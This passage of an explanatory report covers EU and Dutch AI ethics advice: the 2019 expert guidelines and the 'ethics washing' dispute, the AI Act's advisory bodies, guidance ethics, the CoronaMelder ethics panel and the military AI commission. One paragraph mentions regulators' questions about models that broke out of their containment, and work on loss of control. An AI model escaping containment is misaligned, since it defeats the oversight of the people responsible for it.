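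Companies and public bodies still need to know how much human oversight is enough. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued a guide to it while the European technical standard on the subject was still being developed and amendments to the Act were pending. People still use the expert group's 2019 guidelines. For example, the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), started from them to explain human oversight.

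### Was it ethics washing?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who helped to write the guidelines, became their best-known critic. He accused the technology industry of "ethics washing". Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders in Paris this meant organising ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. In an article published when the guidelines came out, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. The EGE had objected to calling machines "autonomous" in much the same way. Yet Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject.

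Metzinger's main complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online shop Zalando, to define some. After a series of workshops they proposed several, including a ban on research into autonomous weapons. According to EUobserver, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told Metzinger to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger said that industry members had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." The final guidelines describe such uses as "critical concerns", and Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

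The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a seat in the group, urged the Commission to draw red lines after all. When the law came, it contained some:

| Metzinger and Bergmann's red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Bans it where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as a search for a kidnapping victim |
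| AI that hides what it is | Allows chatbots but requires disclosure |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, since the Act excludes military systems |

Some of the red lines entered the law, although industry members may have kept them out of the guidelines. This counts against the idea that talk of ethics replaced regulation, though such talk may have delayed it. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing its deadline for the guidelines, and that this gained time for DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws. The group still delivered its recommendations in June 2019, so the pause delayed the work by months rather than years.

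The group's membership is a separate problem. Klöver and Fanta counted 52 members, of whom 26 represented industry and only four were experts in ethics. EUobserver counted 56 members, including 26 from industry and six civil society organisations, and reported that the Commission had originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, connects the expert group to wider efforts by technology companies to let developers assess their own high-risk systems. The final Act allows this for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

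EUobserver also found that at least nine of the group's academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. It named TU Delft as one of these institutions but didn't report that such money had affected van Wynsberghe or Dignum. Floridi, whose Oxford laboratory received money from Google and Microsoft, replied that he worked with full academic freedom. The computer scientist Mohamed Abdalla raised a more persuasive concern, that funding could have an influence without changing anyone's mind if critics of the industry are less likely to apply for it.

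The Commission defended the group's range of expertise and said the group's work had gone beyond ethics. Bonefeld-Dahl called the group "very diverse". Neither answered the objection about numbers, because a group can include every point of view and still give one of them half the seats. But industry didn't win every argument. Other members rejected a proposal by Google's representative to copy part of Google's ethics guidelines into the text.

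At least one disputed cut did not come from companies. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including systems that become so intelligent that they act independently. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Metzinger and other members, reported that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw unless the group removed it. Only a footnote remained, stating that many members thought such risks unrealistic. If this account is right, Dignum, a Delft appointee, helped to remove one of the passages whose loss Metzinger regretted, for reasons unrelated to protecting a business.

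In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) describes how some academics have concluded from ethics washing that other tools should replace ethics, while others warn against treating an attack on the misuse of ethics as an attack on ethics itself. Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher, argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that criticism of AI can become a way for people to hide their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

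In 2019 Metzinger dismissed talk of trustworthy AI as decoration for an investment strategy, but he never gave up on the European project. He told the German higher-education magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right, and that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point against American and Chinese competitors.

### Who advises on the AI Act now?

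The AI Act has its own expert bodies, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts deals mainly with general-purpose models and the risks they pose to society at large. An Advisory Forum covers wider questions, such as technical standards. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the forum has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry.

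Van den Hoven, van Wynsberghe, Dignum and Santoni de Sio are not on the Scientific Panel, but it does include two other members of the 2018 group, Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz. The Commission wanted people who can test models, assess cyber risks and measure computing power. This makes sense for a body that helps enforce a law, since Parliament and the member states have already settled many of the questions about values that the 2018 group had to discuss.

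The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel is planning work on loss of control and has contributed to questions that the Commission's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of their containment. That subject would have surprised many members of the earlier group. These incidents don't require artificial consciousness or superintelligence, which took up most of the 2019 footnote, but Metzinger had also wanted the guidelines to discuss systems that act outside human control.

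## What have these researchers advised the Dutch government?

4TU.Ethics researchers have advised the Dutch government most visibly on CoronaMelder, the country's 2020 contact-tracing app, and on AI in the armed forces. Peter-Paul Verbeek, then at Twente, chaired a panel that wrote an ethical analysis of the app for the Ministry of Health. Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft sat on an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up.

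There are few public documents from their other roles. The 4TU.Ethics list gives no details of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' expert group on big data and privacy, for example, and TU Delft calls van den Hoven an adviser to the Dutch government "in various roles" without specifying them. At the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, which he directs, he told visitors from Luxembourg in June 2025 about the policy advice he had given over the previous three years. The visitors' account, the University of Luxembourg's *ULIDE meets DDEC to explore BeNeLux collaboration on Digital Ethics* (2025), mentions no ministry or committee.

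Verbeek has also served on COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, which is on the 4TU.Ethics list. COMEST advises UNESCO, so its work reaches the Netherlands only as one of many member states.

Sabine Roeser joined a working group at ECP, the public-private platform. ECP had noticed that people had many questions about using technology responsibly, and that naming values and drawing up frameworks were of limited help. According to ECP (2020), a broad working group led by Verbeek and ECP's Daniël Tijink therefore developed a method called guidance ethics (*begeleidingsethiek*). This was probably Roeser's group.

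### What is guidance ethics?

Guidance ethics is a way for the people who will live or work with a technology to discuss how to introduce it well. It comes from Verbeek's view that technologies, from the pencil to AI, have always helped shape how people live. If that is right, people can't judge a technology from outside it. ECP's *Guidance ethics approach* therefore replaces the question of whether to accept a technology with that of how to deal with it responsibly.

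In slides on generative AI in *Waardengedreven Dialogen Digitalisering*, Tijink (2023) contrasted guidance ethics with what he called classical ethics. In classical ethics, experts apply a framework from above to judge whether a technology is permissible, whereas in guidance ethics the people involved start from practice and ask how it could be better.

ECP's *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* (2019), a handbook by Verbeek and Tijink, sets out a three-phase approach, and its test cases include AI in psychiatric care. Suppose a psychiatric ward is considering software that reads the nurses' notes and predicts which patients may become violent. The participants first describe the case. A developer explains that the software gives every patient a score each morning, and a nurse explains what the staff would do with it.

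They then list who is affected, what the effects are and which values are at stake. Nurses may be safer, but a patient with a high score may notice that everyone keeps their distance and become angrier. The values include safety, trust and fair treatment.

Finally, the participants look for possible actions. *Handleiding* (Tijink, 2022), a later manual, divides these into options for technology, processes and behaviour. The developer could make each score expire after a day. The hospital could forbid staff to isolate anyone because of a score alone. Nurses could agree to talk to a patient with a high score before doing anything else.

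Design for values leads to requirements for engineers, as the camera example showed. Guidance ethics also leads to rules and habits, which matter because a ward can misuse even well-designed software. But guidance ethics doesn't require anyone to decide whether to use the technology at all. A ward could agree on twelve good improvements without asking whether hiring another nurse would be better.

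The online course provider FutureLearn describes the method as "positive ethics", which looks for the conditions for what people want rather than the boundaries of what they don't want. It adds that this needn't mean a favourable verdict on the technology, and participants can indeed set conditions that nobody can meet. But a patient may find it hard to set such conditions with the psychiatrist and the developer in the room, so the outcome depends a lot on who attends and how freely they can speak.

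### How did the CoronaMelder panel work?

The advice on CoronaMelder concerned digital ethics rather than AI, since the app used no machine learning. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. When a user tested positive and shared their codes, other phones applied a fixed formula to work out whether their owners had been close to that person for long enough to need a warning.

In April 2020 the ministry had seven candidate corona apps presented at a public "appathon", where experts criticised their privacy, security and accessibility. The ministry then built its own app and published the code. That spring, before the ethical test began, ECP, Twente and 4TU.Ethics submitted ECP's *Voorstel gebruik Aanpak begeleidingsethiek bij introductie van corona-apps*, a proposal to use their method, guidance ethics, for such apps.

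The ministry hired the University of Twente to test the COVID-19 notification app with users, and the work came to include an ethical test. This consisted of an expert panel and a session with citizens. The panel's report is Verbeek, Brey and colleagues (2020), *Ethische analyse van de COVID-19 notificatie-app*. The panel included Verbeek, Philip Brey, Lisette van Gemert and Michiel Heldeweg from Twente, and Lokke Moerel from Tilburg. Rinie van Est, also on the panel, worked at both Eindhoven and the Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and advises parliament.

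The panel first met on 26 June, when one of the app's builders explained the app, and finished its report on 14 July. It worked from public documents and screenshots, and had not yet received the official assessment of the privacy risks. The panel was not entirely separate from the project, because Verbeek and van Gemert also sat on a taskforce that advised the ministry on the app, and van Gemert led the user test.

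The panel chose ten values: voluntary use, effectiveness, privacy, justice, inclusiveness, fair procedure, responsibility, prevention of misuse, civil liberties, and necessity and proportionality. It then checked the app and the plans for it against each value.

The panel held that using the app isn't voluntary just because no law requires it. If a football stadium admits only people with the app, or an insurer charges everyone else more, people don't have a free choice. The panel therefore approved of a feature that let users delete a warning, because an employer who demanded to see their phone would then learn nothing from it.

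In judging the app's effectiveness, the panel wanted false alarms to count more than missed contacts. A false alarm could send someone into quarantine unnecessarily, while a user the app failed to warn was no worse off than without the app. In the ministry's Bluetooth test, the app gave a warning in 73% of the situations where it should have, and gave none in 73% of those where it shouldn't have. At those rates, if a hundred users each had one encounter and ten of the encounters were risky, the app would correctly warn roughly seven users and wrongly warn roughly 24.

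However, the panel's argument does not account for other people. A user who gets no warning may infect someone who never installed the app, and that person is worse off than if the warning had come.

The panel's advice on justice was more practical. It recommended that the government find out whether the burdens fell on groups such as self-employed people, who lose income in quarantine, and seasonal workers in crowded housing, who may have nowhere to isolate. It also recommended that the government consider offering these groups money or alternative housing. The panel asked, too, whether undocumented migrants could be sure that contacting the health service would not get them reported to the authorities.

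Two of the values conflicted. Under voluntary use, the panel wrote that users should always decide for themselves whether to share their codes after a positive test. Under responsibility, it wrote that the app should assume that users want to warn others, and so needn't ask whether they agree. Its compromise was that users would start the sharing themselves, but the app would present this as the next step instead of asking for consent. However, someone who sees a "next step" may not realise that they can stop.

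The panel could also have asked whether the Netherlands needed an app at all, a question that guidance ethics tends to leave out. Instead, when assessing necessity, it assumed that the app was at least desirable and that no less burdensome alternative existed. It criticised the lack of a broad study of the app's effects on society, but recommended one only after the launch.

The citizens met on 14 August. According to the University of Twente's *Ethical test*, they included restaurant owners, physiotherapists and police officers. Verbeek said the session would look for changes to the app, the rules around it and how people used it, since many of the ethical questions were about more than design. The University of Twente's *News and images* reported that the organisers expected to give the ministry their recommendations about two weeks later. The minister was then planning a national launch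 on 1 September, so the citizens' ideas would have arrived too late for any large change before the launch.

### What reached the app and the law?

On 16 July the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, listed the panel's ten values in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2020). He promised to take its recommendations into account in building, introducing and explaining the app. Several of them do match the law that followed, but the dates matter:

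| The panel's recommendation | What the law contained | Could it have come from the panel? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee voluntary use | A ban on forcing anyone to use the app, with up to six months' detention or a fine | No, it was already in the July draft |
| Make the app temporary | Expiry after six months unless extended | No, it was already in the July draft |
| Switch the app off automatically when the law expires | No such rule in the bill | – |
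| Limit the app to fighting Covid-19 | An explicit limit on the use of personal data | Possibly, as it was added after July |
| Set out how people can get information and complain | A duty on the minister to explain both | Possibly, as it was added after July |

The July draft is the Dutch government's *Tijdelijke wet notificatieapplicatie covid-19*, a temporary law on the app. According to the health ministry (Ministerie van VWS), the draft went to the Council of State, which advises on bills, on 13 July, one day before the panel finished. An internal ministry note shows that the ban on compulsion had come from an earlier, wider Covid bill, and the minister had opposed compulsion as early as April.

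The limit on data use and the duty to explain complaints are more likely to reflect the panel's influence. Both are in the bill that the Nederlandse regering (2020) submitted to parliament, but not in the July draft. But other advisers, including the Council of State, had also commented in the meantime. Complaints and redress were also among the six issues in the Rathenau Instituut's *Considerations arising from the letter to parliament on the introduction of ‘CoronaMelder’* (2020).

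The panel had also wanted the supporting rules in place before the launch. The minister waited for a law, but the Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport told parliament that he had started the urgent procedure because of advice from the data protection authority. The app launched on 10 October.

The panel had said that the government could make a moral appeal to citizens to install the app. Ministry staff went further and emailed meal delivery companies, the postal company PostNL and the motoring association ANWB without making it clear enough that use was voluntary. In *Memorie van antwoord*, a reply to the Senate, de Jonge (2020) admitted that the ministry should not have suggested that employers ask their staff to download the app, because employers have authority over them. The new ban would not have helped, since the Dutch state can't be prosecuted for breaking it.

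De Jonge also promised to end the app if continuous evaluation showed that it didn't help find infected people faster or had unacceptable side effects. The panel had asked for regular evaluations with independent experts. *Grip op de CoronaMelder* (van Gemert Pijnen, Bolman and colleagues, 2021), one of the studies that the ministry commissioned, looked at people's experiences with the app between November 2020 and January 2021. Its first author had already led the user test and sat on the ethics panel, so she knew the app well but was not an outsider.

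### What did Eindhoven contribute?

There is little public record of Eindhoven researchers giving advice on AI and data, and most of the recorded advice was given through the Rathenau Institute. Lambèr Royakkers, an ethicist at Eindhoven, wrote the institute's 2017 report *Opwaarderen*, on protecting public values in a digital society, with Linda Kool, Jelte Timmer and van Est. Verbeek and colleagues used it as one of five background sources for their analysis of CoronaMelder, so some of this work for parliament also reached a ministry.

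Van Est's two posts put him in an unusual position, because he helped advise the minister on the app while his institute advised the parliament that had to check the minister's plans. The institute raised the country's dependence on Google and Apple, whose software the app needed, as an issue in its own right, whereas the panel had mainly asked the ministry to find out whether the two companies collected data about the app's use.

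### What came of the commission on military AI?

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at a summit in The Hague in 2023. The foreign ministry asked the think tank HCSS to run the commission's secretariat. Van den Hoven became one of its 17 commissioners in 2024, under chair Byung-se Yun and alongside computer scientists such as Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. His HCSS biography lists a handbook he co-edited on meaningful human control, the subject of his work with Santoni de Sio.

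GC REAIM published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025 and then closed. The report's main idea is that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and into the institutions that use it.

Suppose an army orders software that marks buildings as possible targets. Its lawyers can do little more than approve or reject the software if they first see it on delivery. If they join at the start, they can require it to show the age of every image, so that an officer notices that the "barracks" was photographed five months ago and may now shelter families. The army must also give that officer enough time and authority to reject the target.

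This is close to design for values, but crediting van den Hoven with it would be wrong, because HCSS states that the chair and the commissioners are jointly responsible for the report's views.

Some recommendations were more political. UNODA (2025), the United Nations' disarmament office, noted in remarks on the report that the commissioners called for a legally binding instrument to keep decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control. They also wanted a permanent international dialogue open to all.

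Prime Minister Dick Schoof presented the report to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. That December, the defence and foreign ministers told parliament in a letter that they would discuss the recommendations with other countries (*Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025). The defence ministry was examining how to carry out the recommendations for armed forces. The ministers also warned that conflicting geopolitical interests limited the prospects for international rules.

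The defence minister was similarly cautious at the next summit, in Spain. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Brekelmans (2026) called it unacceptable to entrust life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control. He proposed building on the commission's work with a network of experts from armed forces, industry, universities and civil society, but insisted that regulation "must be practical". Neither his speech nor the ministers' letter mentioned the binding rule on nuclear weapons.
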